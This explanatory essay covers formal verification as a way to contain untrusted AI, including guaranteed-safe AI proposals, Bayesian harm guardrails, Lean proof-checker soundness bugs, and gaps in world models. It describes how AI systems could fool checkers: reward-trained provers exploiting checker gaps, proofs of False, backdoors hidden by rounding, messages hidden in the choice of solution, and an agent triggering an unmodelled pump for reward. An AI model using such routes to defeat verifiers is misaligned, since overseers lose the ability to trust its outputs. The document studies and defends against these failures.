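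A level 6 method would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever, and level 7 combines this with fuzzing that uses information about the system's internals. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains unchecked when the designers have to stop, which levels 6 and 7 lack. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero if there is a formal proof. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read and check.

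Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or above. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people can inspect the few hundred lines of a proof checker instead of reading an enormous proof. The tank proof reaches level 10.

A high level for one component does not make up for a low level for another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator establishes what happens in the simulator, but nobody understands how that simulator works, so the proof does not establish that the same will happen in the real world.

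### Deploying within stated limits

A proof that holds forever in the model may not hold forever in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the tank's model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any half hour. The guaranteed probability is then about 99.5% for a day but only about 17% for a year. The calculation suits errors like unforecast storms better than errors that an agent seeks out.

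One response is to deploy the policy for a fixed period, then shut it down unless a new verification succeeds. A shorter period also makes the proof easier to find. Another response is to monitor the model's assumptions while the policy runs. If the tank's level rises by 0.7 metres in half an hour with the valve closed, the inflow has exceeded the model's assumed maximum of 1.2 metres per hour and the proof no longer applies.

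Something else must then take over, since turning off a controller can itself be dangerous, for example in a moving car. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Suppose the inflow to the tank jumps to 2.4 metres per hour just after a reading slightly below 6 metres. The level reaches at most 7.2 metres by the next reading, when the controller opens the valve. The water still rises at 0.4 metres per hour with the valve open, so the backup has two hours to divert the inflow before the level passes 8 metres.

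### Why advocates expect this to stop exploitation

Alignment researchers distinguish several ways a trained AI could turn out badly. For example, it might have learned a different goal from the intended one, or it might behave well only while it believes people are testing it. Dalrymple argues that formal verification makes these distinctions unnecessary. A proof that covers every possible run of a policy rules out behaviour that violates the specification, whatever its cause. Even if an AI that wanted to flood the town had designed the tank controller, the water level would stay between 3.4 and 6.6 metres.

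This is the strongest part of the case, and it is correct relative to the specification and the model. It does not protect against harm through a channel the model leaves out, such as a network connection on the valve's control box.

The untrusted AI also has little influence over the verdict. Solvers for logical and optimisation problems often use rules of thumb to decide where to search next. A bad rule slows a well-designed solver but doesn't make it accept a wrong answer. Dalrymple wants powerful AI to guide the search in this way, and considers this role a poor way for several AIs to coordinate with one another or gain power in the world. But an AI that cannot get a false proof accepted can still choose which of many valid solutions to submit.

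Dalrymple's third argument is that the specification need not capture everything people value. It only has to state a conservative property that limits the worst harms and secures some minimum of good outcomes. This property should hold in every outcome that people would endorse on reflection, and it should rule out any outcome in which humanity doesn't survive. Many different properties could meet both conditions, so the designers don't have to find exactly the right one. Dalrymple compares the property to law, which has reduced serious harms by setting increasingly formal limits on them without defining a good life.

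Under this argument, a specification can contain less, but its contents still have to be right. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable against a strong optimizer.

Dalrymple argues that a large community of experts could audit the scientific assumptions in the world model, even though the AI's design and proof may be far too complex for people to follow. His reason is that good scientific theories tend to be short, while good designs, such as a modern computer chip, can have billions of parts. The model also doesn't have to predict the future in detail. For example, it might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1% without forecasting the weather on any given day.

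Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate enough models are possible. This doesn't show that the verifier's model will be accurate, because the AI may have an accurate model that the people writing the verifier's model lack.

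Dalrymple also expected that, if the plan's main assumptions were false, people would find out before deployment and the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is true if nobody can write the model or no policy passes, because nothing then leaves the containment vessel. But a subtle error in the model gives no such warning, because the proof still succeeds. The alignment researcher Nate Soares, among others, doubts that the plan avoids the hard part of the problem.

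### Bounding the risk with learned theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a variant for cases where nobody can write down the right world model. A machine learning system updates the plausibility of many theories of the world as data arrives. Before the agent acts, a guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The developers need a source of data about harm but don't have to define it formally.

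Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the others can outweigh the one who is right. Suppose nine of ten members see no risk in an action and the tenth sees a 90% risk. The average is 9%, which is below a 10% threshold, so the action would be allowed. If the committee instead uses its highest estimate, the result can never be lower than the correct one.

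Real theories differ in plausibility, and a guardrail that blocked an action whenever any theory predicted harm, however far-fetched the theory, would block everything. So Bengio and colleagues take plausibility into account. Let *p*(τ) be the plausibility of theory τ given the data, and *h*(τ) the probability of harm that it assigns to the proposed action. The guardrail picks the theory τ′ that maximizes *p*(τ)*h*(τ) and uses *h*(τ′) as its estimate of the probability of harm.

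With enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. If the observations are independent and come from the same source, the true theory τ\* eventually becomes the most plausible, so *p*(τ\*) ≥ *p*(τ′). Since τ′ has the largest product, *p*(τ′)*h*(τ′) ≥ *p*(τ\*)*h*(τ\*). Together, these inequalities imply *h*(τ′) ≥ *h*(τ\*). The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, and it requires the initial set of theories to include τ\* with a plausibility above zero.

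An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. To handle this, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least plausible. They keep each theory whose plausibility is at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of itself and all theories ranked above it, and use the highest estimate of harm among the kept theories as the bound. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial plausibility, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if that initial plausibility is one in 1,000 and the designers want 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100,000. In practice, the designers don't know the true theory's initial plausibility.

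The remaining theories work much like a credal set, except that the data helps decide which theories belong. As with a credal set, more caution can mean less reward. Bengio and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which the agent earns rewards but a reward above a certain threshold sets off an explosion. They ran 10,000 games of at most 25 steps for each guardrail. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died and earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened, and the agent died often. At that setting, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

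Even a guardrail that used the true theory did badly when it allowed a 10% risk at each step. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death 25 times has about a 93% chance of dying. To make a system safe, designers therefore have to limit the risk over a whole run, not only the risk of each action.

The variant also partly addresses tampering. Harm may be what actually happens under one theory and whatever the sensors record under another. No data can distinguish the two theories while the sensors work, so with a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both. If the theory about actual harm counts interference with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before the sensors produce any misleading data.

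These results assume that the system calculates the plausibilities exactly, which takes too much computation in practice. Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to approximate them, and they list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". The theorem rules out underestimates only under its assumptions, so it doesn't cover a trained approximation, which is the kind of evaluator Turner and Baker's argument was about.

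### The programme in 2026

The largest attempt to put the plan into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple was its first director. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in applications such as balancing an electricity grid, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024).

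The programme has since changed course twice. It cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine learning team because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon acquire the needed skills. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and verification. The programme also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity its focus. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new security projects that share £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

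Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. Ammann says the aim changed because AI progressed faster than expected and because timely international agreement to require gatekeepers became less likely. Neither reason is that the method failed, but the programme has not shown that it works on an open-ended physical system. The move to cybersecurity favours problems where the world model can be smaller, though Ammann still lists water and wastewater operations among the possible applications. As AI does more of the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so part of the programme builds tools to help people audit both.

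Dalrymple still thinks the method is technically feasible. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that people could contain a superintelligent AI for another 20 or 30 years and get useful work out of it wherever they can reliably audit the specification. But he has given up on the premise that every developer with enough computing power would agree to work this way, partly because China is trying to make its own advanced chips. He now expects both rogue and well-aligned AIs, and wants verification tools to help the aligned ones prove things to each other and form a defensive coalition.

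Dalrymple has also come to oppose a common use of verifiers in training. He blames the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 on too much training with automatically checked rewards, and he urges laboratories to have models grade their own work wisely instead. In the 2025 interview, he had said that feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder to game than feedback from tests. The two views are compatible, because a reward that is hard to fake can still train a model to optimize for little except passing.

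In Dalrymple's 2026 proposal, the contained AI should prove that its answer meets the specification, and the specification should also have exactly one solution. The AI can then give the answer or withhold it, but it cannot hide anything in its choice of answer. To narrow the solutions to one, Dalrymple imagines a ranked list of perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as choosing the smoothest of several otherwise equal designs for a mask. He estimates that tasks which allow such specifications generate 5 to 12% of GDP.

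In the tank example, an ordinary specification leaves many safe controllers to choose from. A controller like the one above, with an opening level and a lower closing level in whole centimetres, is safe if it opens at 7.4 metres or below and closes at 2.6 metres or above. There are 115,440 of these, so the choice among them could carry a hidden message of about 17 bits, roughly two letters of text. Using the widest gap between the two levels as a tiebreaker leaves only one controller, which opens at 7.4 metres and closes at 2.6. That controller lets the water come almost to 8 metres and almost to 2, with no margin for an error in the model. Using the largest margin as the tiebreaker instead leaves three controllers tied, and all three would open and close the valve far more often.

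## Securing the proof checker

A formal proof has so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The program that checks the proof can have bugs, even if the rules of logic it applies are exact.

The worst bugs let the checker accept a proof of *False*, a statement that can never be true. Every other statement follows from it. Suppose the checker accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Adding 8 to both sides gives 8 = 9, so the checker would also accept a proof that a reservoir rising to nine metres stays within an eight-metre limit. An error in the world model helps only plans that depend on it, but an actor with a proof of *False* can use it to prove that any plan is safe.

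### The kernel and the code around it

People and AI systems usually write a Lean proof as a series of short commands, such as one to simplify an expression or split the argument into cases. A large body of code turns these commands into a *proof term*, which records every logical step. The kernel then checks the proof term, so nobody has to trust the code that produced it.

The checker's verdict still depends on the *trusted base*, which is all the software, hardware and assumptions accepted without proof. For Lean, this includes the kernel, the compiler that built it, the runtime system that manages its memory and the axioms of the logic.

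A small kernel is easier to inspect, but even Lean's contains intricate code. The kernel has to handle *inductive types*, which define a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number followed by another list. Definitions can also be nested, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel has to check each definition and generate rules for reasoning about the new type.

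Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he prefers a design that Robin Milner introduced about fifty years ago. In that design, theorems belong to a protected data type, and only the rules of inference can create them, so the system does not have to store proof terms. This saves a lot of memory but leaves no complete proof for a second program to check. That probably matters to someone who has to judge proofs from an actor that might cheat, though it may not matter to a mathematician who only wants to avoid honest mistakes.

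### Comparing the proved statement with the requested one

An AI can get a bad proof accepted without exploiting a flaw in the kernel. DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for proofs that passed the checker. In May 2025, Lean users discussed a flaw that the model had exploited. One of its accepted proofs was supposed to show that if *n* non-negative numbers multiply to 1, they add up to at least *n*. The theorem is true, but a crucial step of the proof contained only a command to search Lean's library for something useful, and the search did not complete the step.

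In the online discussion *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025), a developer posting as GasStationManager argued that a model will find any flaw in its checker if it explores enough. Jason Rute, another participant, thought that DeepSeek had relied too much on the code outside the kernel. If Lean drops a theorem before it reaches the kernel, the kernel never checks it and reports no errors. Rute also suspected that the model might have mistaken the gap for a legitimate step. The proof would have received the same reward whether the model used the gap by mistake or deliberately.

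The remedy is to compare what the kernel has accepted with what the builder asked for. Rute (2025) called for a tool that compares both the statement and the axioms. It may wrongly reject an unusual proof, but it must never wrongly accept one. The axioms matter because the logic accepts them without proof, so an actor that could add its own might add "this plan is safe". According to *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), GasStationManager's SafeVerify already made both comparisons and ran the proof through the kernel again. By October 2025, the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, was building an official tool, which became Comparator.

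To use Comparator, the builder writes the theorem in one file, with a placeholder for the proof, and the actor submits its proof in another. The builder also lists the permitted axioms, and the example settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, allow three standard ones. This setup stops an actor from proving an easier theorem under the same name, or from redefining "at most" so that a false claim about the water level becomes true.

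The list of axioms also shows when a proof enlarges the trusted base. Lean can compile a calculation and run it as an ordinary program, which is much faster than evaluating it in the kernel. The proof then depends on the compiler, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. GasStationManager found that 11 published solutions by another AI prover, Kimina, used this shortcut on a benchmark of mathematics problems. One used it only to count the members of a small set, which seems harmless.

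The shortcut can also let a false proof through. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug the company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. When compiled, one of Lean's functions for cutting up text gave a different result from the one its logical definition required. This contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The bug was outside the kernel, and the proof depended on an extra axiom, so a checker that permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected it.

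### Rechecking in a separate process

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it. Mathematicians use them to introduce notation and automate proofs, but a malicious program could tamper with the kernel's memory or add a theorem that the kernel never checked. The defence is to save the proof and check it again in a fresh process, where the malicious program isn't running.

How the proof passes from one process to the other also matters. According to the Lean manual, lean4checker, an early rechecking tool, catches programs that bypass the kernel. But it reads Lean's compiled files without validating their format, so an attacker could supply a malformed one. Hanson (2026) demonstrated such an attack in January in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. The kernel's arithmetic treated a malformed number as both above and below the same limit, and both lean4checker and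 SafeVerify accepted the resulting invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The exploit did not work on Comparator, which writes the proof out as text and reads it back in. This turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, so the proof failed. Henrik Böving, Comparator's developer, explained in the discussion that the tool treats every submitted file as malicious. GasStationManager updated SafeVerify to catch the exploit within six hours of Hanson's post.

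Exploiting a kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed on 22 July 2026 also required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. As the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) points out, such a program could already get a false theorem accepted in more direct ways, and the bug did not affect Comparator.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

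The next bug did affect Comparator. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI assistance, that passed both Lean's kernel and *nanoda*, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

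The disproof was false. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, traced it to two unrelated bugs. When Lean's kernel processed certain nested inductive types, it skipped one part of the definition. Nanoda inspected that part, but the version in use was a week old and failed to check a name in one kind of expression. The disproof put that kind of expression in the part that Lean's kernel skipped.

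A second checker gives less protection against an actor that knows a bug in each checker than against chance errors. If two checkers each miss 1% of the false proofs that arise by chance, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only one in 10,000. But an actor that knows both bugs can try to combine them in one proof, and in this case the first bug left a convenient place to exploit the second. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen the public report of the nanoda bug.

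Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) urged people who check potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

The code outside the kernel would have caught the bad definition, but the exploit sent the definition straight to the kernel. Some users suggested restricting the programs that can do this. De Moura called the idea misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject a bad definition by itself, wherever it came from.

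### Eight soundness bugs in a month

After the two July bugs, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's official kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found six more programming mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of them as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove False, two in the kernel and one in the runtime system. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the fixes. Including the two July bugs but not the possible one, this makes eight soundness bugs in releases from 22 July to 21 August. People found all eight with the help of AI.

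| Fix released in 2026 | Fault | Did nanoda reject the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check for undefined variables | Not reported |
| 28 July | Unchecked part of a nested type | Only after its own bug fix |
| 10 August | Three further programming mistakes | Yes |
| 21 August | Answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | Yes |
| 21 August | Missing check on whether an expression was a proposition | No |
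| 21 August | Memory corruption from an overflowing counter | Yes |

Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every example in Selsam's first batch. These examples came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from a false proof submitted as genuine, but they show that a second kernel can help.

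How much a second proof checker helps depends on how independent it is of the official kernel. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was a port of the official kernel's. Nanoda, another checker, had the same fault as the official kernel in deciding whether an expression was a proposition, although the developers believe lean4lean did not. Running current versions of both would therefore probably have stopped both false proofs, while either one alone would have missed one.

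According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the three bugs from OpenAI's internal models required deliberately constructed input and did not threaten people who check only their own code. The earlier five also required someone to bypass Lean's ordinary source language. This is reassuring for most mathematicians, but much less so for someone who plans to check proofs from a powerful and untrusted actor that might construct such input.

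### Rounding errors in neural-network verifiers

Researchers had already exploited the difference between exact arithmetic and computer arithmetic in verifiers for neural networks. Such a verifier might be used to prove that no small change to an image alters the label a network gives it. Many verifiers assumed exact arithmetic, but computers usually round. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 is rounded to 10¹⁶. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

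In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed how to search for images that a verifier wrongly certified as safe from small changes. Dániel Zombori and co-authors went further in 2021 and designed a network to deceive the verifier. They combined numbers of very different sizes so that rounding hid a backdoor from the verifier. The backdoor was a pattern in the input that changed the network's behaviour. Slightly changing the network's weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and co-authors expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

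Rounding in the verifier's own calculations can cause a checker error, which exact fractions can prevent. Exact fractions don't help with a model error, which occurs when the verifier correctly analyses an idealised network but the real one rounds. To prevent that, the verifier has to use bounds wide enough to cover any rounding in the real network.

Lean's kernel avoids this problem because it calculates with exact whole numbers, but it relies on other software for its arithmetic. Some official Linux releases used an old version of GMP, a standard library for very large numbers, with bugs that could make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases. The August update replaced that version.

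### Kernels that come with a proof

By October 2026, Lean shipped with four additional kernels, including nanoda and lean4lean. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new command, `lake check`, that exports a proof and rechecks it inside a sandbox. A stricter mode runs all the kernels, along with a version of the official one that stops if its memory is corrupted.

One of the new kernels, *con-leche*, comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. False doesn't hold in any model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it as long as the program runs as written. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel like those of July and August.

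The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. There is also a circularity, since the official Lean kernel checked the proof. The known ways to get a wrong proof past that kernel required deliberately constructed input, so it seems unlikely that one passed by accident. This is less reassuring to a builder who suspects that the AI itself might cheat.

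Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime system. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, as a kernel called *con-ron*. He then used a verification tool to prove that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug would now have to affect both languages to make both kernels accept an invalid proof, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

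Ordinary proofs can be checked quickly. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematical library, which has 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. But AI has made far larger proofs possible. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, and another project has more than 50 million. De Moura says the current way of using external kernels doesn't scale to projects this large. The largest proofs, which people are least able to read, may therefore also be the hardest to check independently.

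### Kernel bugs and the errors of a trained evaluator

The 2026 bugs support the view that the logic is exact but the program that implements it is not. De Moura stressed that the Collatz bug was in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory. This distinction matters for the repair, but a builder has to rely on the implementation, which accepted the false disproof.

Still, kernel bugs are easier to recognize and fix than a trained evaluator's errors. If a network overrates a plan, someone has to judge the plan to discover the error, and further training may leave similar errors in place. A proof of False is indisputably a bug, and developers can usually find the faulty lines and fix them. They can then add a test to keep the bug from returning and recheck every old proof with the corrected kernel. Repeated searches for bugs can therefore make a kernel steadily safer, and a consistency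 proof can rule out a whole class of mistakes at once.

An exploit may go unnoticed. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture would attract experts, but a faulty proof about a pumping schedule probably wouldn't. The actor can also hide the exploit in a long proof that its plan meets the specification, instead of submitting a bare proof of False. GasStationManager warned in 2025 that training rewards a model for breaking its checker and doesn't alert anyone when the model succeeds.

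One suggestion in that discussion was to plant *canaries*, statements that the builder knows to be false. If the AI proves one, the checker has a bug. A related test asks for proofs of both a statement and its negation. Rute pointed out that a model might never attempt an obviously false statement but might attempt a subtle one. GasStationManager worried that if developers discard every model caught this way, they may be left with models that avoid canaries but exploit the same bug elsewhere.

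Another suggestion was to have a second AI read the proof without using Lean. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and both found the unfinished step in the DeepSeek proof. But both also rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 whole numbers below 1,000 have three divisors, because they had trouble following the proof's commands. Newer models would presumably do better. Even so, a second AI is a trained evaluator, so it can help look for suspicious proofs but shouldn't be able to overrule a rejection by the kernel.

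### Before trusting a verdict

Someone who says they "checked a proof in Lean" may have run far fewer than all of these checks. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warned that AI-generated code needs further tests and that nobody had yet run them systematically on this collection.

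A builder should write the theorem, including the specification and world model, in a file that the actor can't change. The actor's submission should run only in a sandbox, and the proof should be exported from there as text for a fresh process to check. Comparator can then confirm that the proved statement matches the builder's theorem and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, which should not include the compiled shortcut.

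The final check should use current versions of several kernels, at least one of them independent of the official code and at least one with a consistency proof. If any kernel rejects the proof, crashes or runs out of time, the builder should reject the plan until someone finds out why. This will sometimes block a good plan, but otherwise an actor could get a bad plan through by crashing the one kernel that would have rejected its proof. Proofs that are too large for the independent kernels should not pass just because the official kernel accepts them.

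Kernels can agree even when the builder asked for the wrong theorem. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) got six kernel checks to accept a misleading version of a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

Some systems can avoid much of the risk by accepting only a narrow kind of plan. The water-tank controller, for example, needs just an opening level, a closing level and a claimed range. A short program could check these with exact arithmetic, and a person could review the program. An actor that can submit only four numbers has far less room to exploit a bug than one that can submit millions of lines of Lean.

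The builder should also keep every accepted proof and recheck it whenever someone finds a kernel bug. Suppose Lean and nanoda had both accepted a plan on 20 August 2026 because of a fault they shared. A recheck with the next day's release would have rejected it. If the plan took a week to carry out, the operators could still have stopped it, but if it did irreversible harm on the first day, the recheck would have come too late. Plans that could do irreversible harm that quickly call for a longer wait and a fresh search for bugs before anyone carries them out.

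## Testing whether the world model covers what the agent can do

Even a proof checker without bugs confirms only that a plan meets its specification in the world model. It does not show that the model matches the world, a problem computer scientists were already arguing about in the 1980s.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up echoes from the rising Moon. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York that day. Smith argues that proving the station's software correct would probably not have prevented the error, because the program met the designers' model of the sky, which left out the Moon.

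Smith points out that logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but none of how a model relates to the world. Simulation doesn't help, because a simulator runs on the same kind of model. Smith wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and speak of "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions.

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that people can prove things about an algorithm, because it is a logical structure, but that no proof could ever guarantee the performance of a program running on a computer, which is a physical cause. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this refutes only someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about simplified models, and Newton's laws are accurate enough to land people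 on the Moon. The engineers behind seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, still test the code that their proofs assume is correct, and they test whether the kernel's interface does what they intended.

Paulson also explains why testing can't replace proof. A computer system can resemble a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. A test driver would almost certainly never encounter that condition, but an agent that gained something from the explosion could put the leaves there.

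### A valid proof and an overflowing tank

The proof for the water-tank controller assumes that the inflow stays between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per hour. Suppose a storm raises it to 3 metres per hour when the level is at 6.6 metres, the highest the proof allows. The open valve drains 2 metres per hour, so the water rises by 1 metre per hour and passes 8 metres after 1.4 hours. The proof remains valid, and every kernel that accepted it before would still accept it, because it covers only inflows within the assumed range.

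A system can still meet its specification when an assumption in its proof is false. The same controller keeps the water below 7 metres at any inflow from 1.2 up to 2 metres per hour. With the valve closed, the level can rise by at most 1 metre from a reading just below 6, and with the valve open it can't rise at all. Designers should work out such margins for each assumption in a proof, since the margins show which errors in the model matter most.

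The weather doesn't depend on which controller the designers choose, so they can use rainfall records to estimate how often the inflow exceeds 2 metres per hour. If it happens too often, they can dig an overflow channel.

### When the agent causes the flood

Now suppose the controller's computer can also send three-digit maintenance codes over the waterworks' network. The model includes the valve and the water but not the codes. In reality, one of the thousand codes starts a river pump that raises the inflow to 3 metres per hour. A controller that works the valve as before and also sends this code passes with the same proof, because the calculation of the water level doesn't include the codes.

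If the controller sends one code at random, the chance that it starts the pump is 0.1%. But suppose the water leaving the tank drives a small turbine, and the operators reward the AI for the electricity the turbine generates. At the normal inflow, the valve is open about half the time. When the pump is running, the valve stays open, so the turbine produces about twice as much power, even after the tank overflows. An AI that tries the codes on the real system and keeps whichever earns the most will find the pump within a thousand tries, or on the first try if it has read the pump's manual. The model's error is the same as before, but the chance that the accepted controller relies on it has risen from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

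This undermines Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation of how long a guarantee lasts. The calculation gives the model a small chance of being wrong at each step, but an agent that knows the pump code can make the model wrong at any step it chooses.

The AI in this example learns something about the pump that the verifier's model lacks. If it searched only inside that model, no code would appear to gain anything, and it would start the pump only by accident. Withholding feedback from the real system therefore gives some protection against omissions, though less if the AI has already read about pumps during training. The AI could still exploit an effect that the model contains but gets wrong, as the simulated robot did when it hooked its legs together and slid.

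### Bugs at the edges of verified software

Verified software offers some evidence about where a proof's assumptions fail in practice. For example, ten AI agents wrote and verified a compression program, lean-zip, in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

The essay *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzing programs for about 19 hours and wrote 48 exploit files based on known flaws in older compression software. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover.

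The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime system, which proofs about Lean programs assume is correct. When a program asks for space for *n* bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If *n* is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the program may write far past the end of them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

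The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, for which nobody had written theorems. This code used the file size stated in an archive's header without checking it. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program request more memory than the computer had and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the stated size first.

An older and larger study had similar results. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data. The researchers read the code, injected network and disk faults, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the *shim layer*, the mostly unverified code that connects the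 verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications or the tests based on them. The table gives four of the shim-layer bugs.

| System | Assumption | What happened instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | One network read returns a whole request | The read returned part of a request | The server crashed |
| Verdi | A saved file that won't open doesn't exist | The operating system had a temporary fault | The server ignored its saved data |
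| Verdi | The program never runs out of stack memory | One server fell over 500,000 requests behind | The lead server crashed |
| Chapar | The network delivers each packet once | A packet arrived twice | An old value replaced a newer one |

One of the tool bugs made IronFleet's build system pass any program, even one that asserted a falsehood, if the underlying prover crashed. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

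Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, which are hard to get right. Four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year. The systems differ too much to compare totals, but the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that proofs work where people apply them. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

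The location of the bugs is less reassuring for someone who wants to contain an AI, because they clustered in a few hundred lines that connect verified code to everything else, and a contained AI's outputs have to pass through code of that kind. The researchers were also looking for bugs one at a time and had no incentive to combine them.

### A Wi-Fi handshake with a security proof

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, researchers published proof sketches for the core of this handshake and judged it secure. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without guessing the password, using an attack known as KRACK. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) explains how the attack works.

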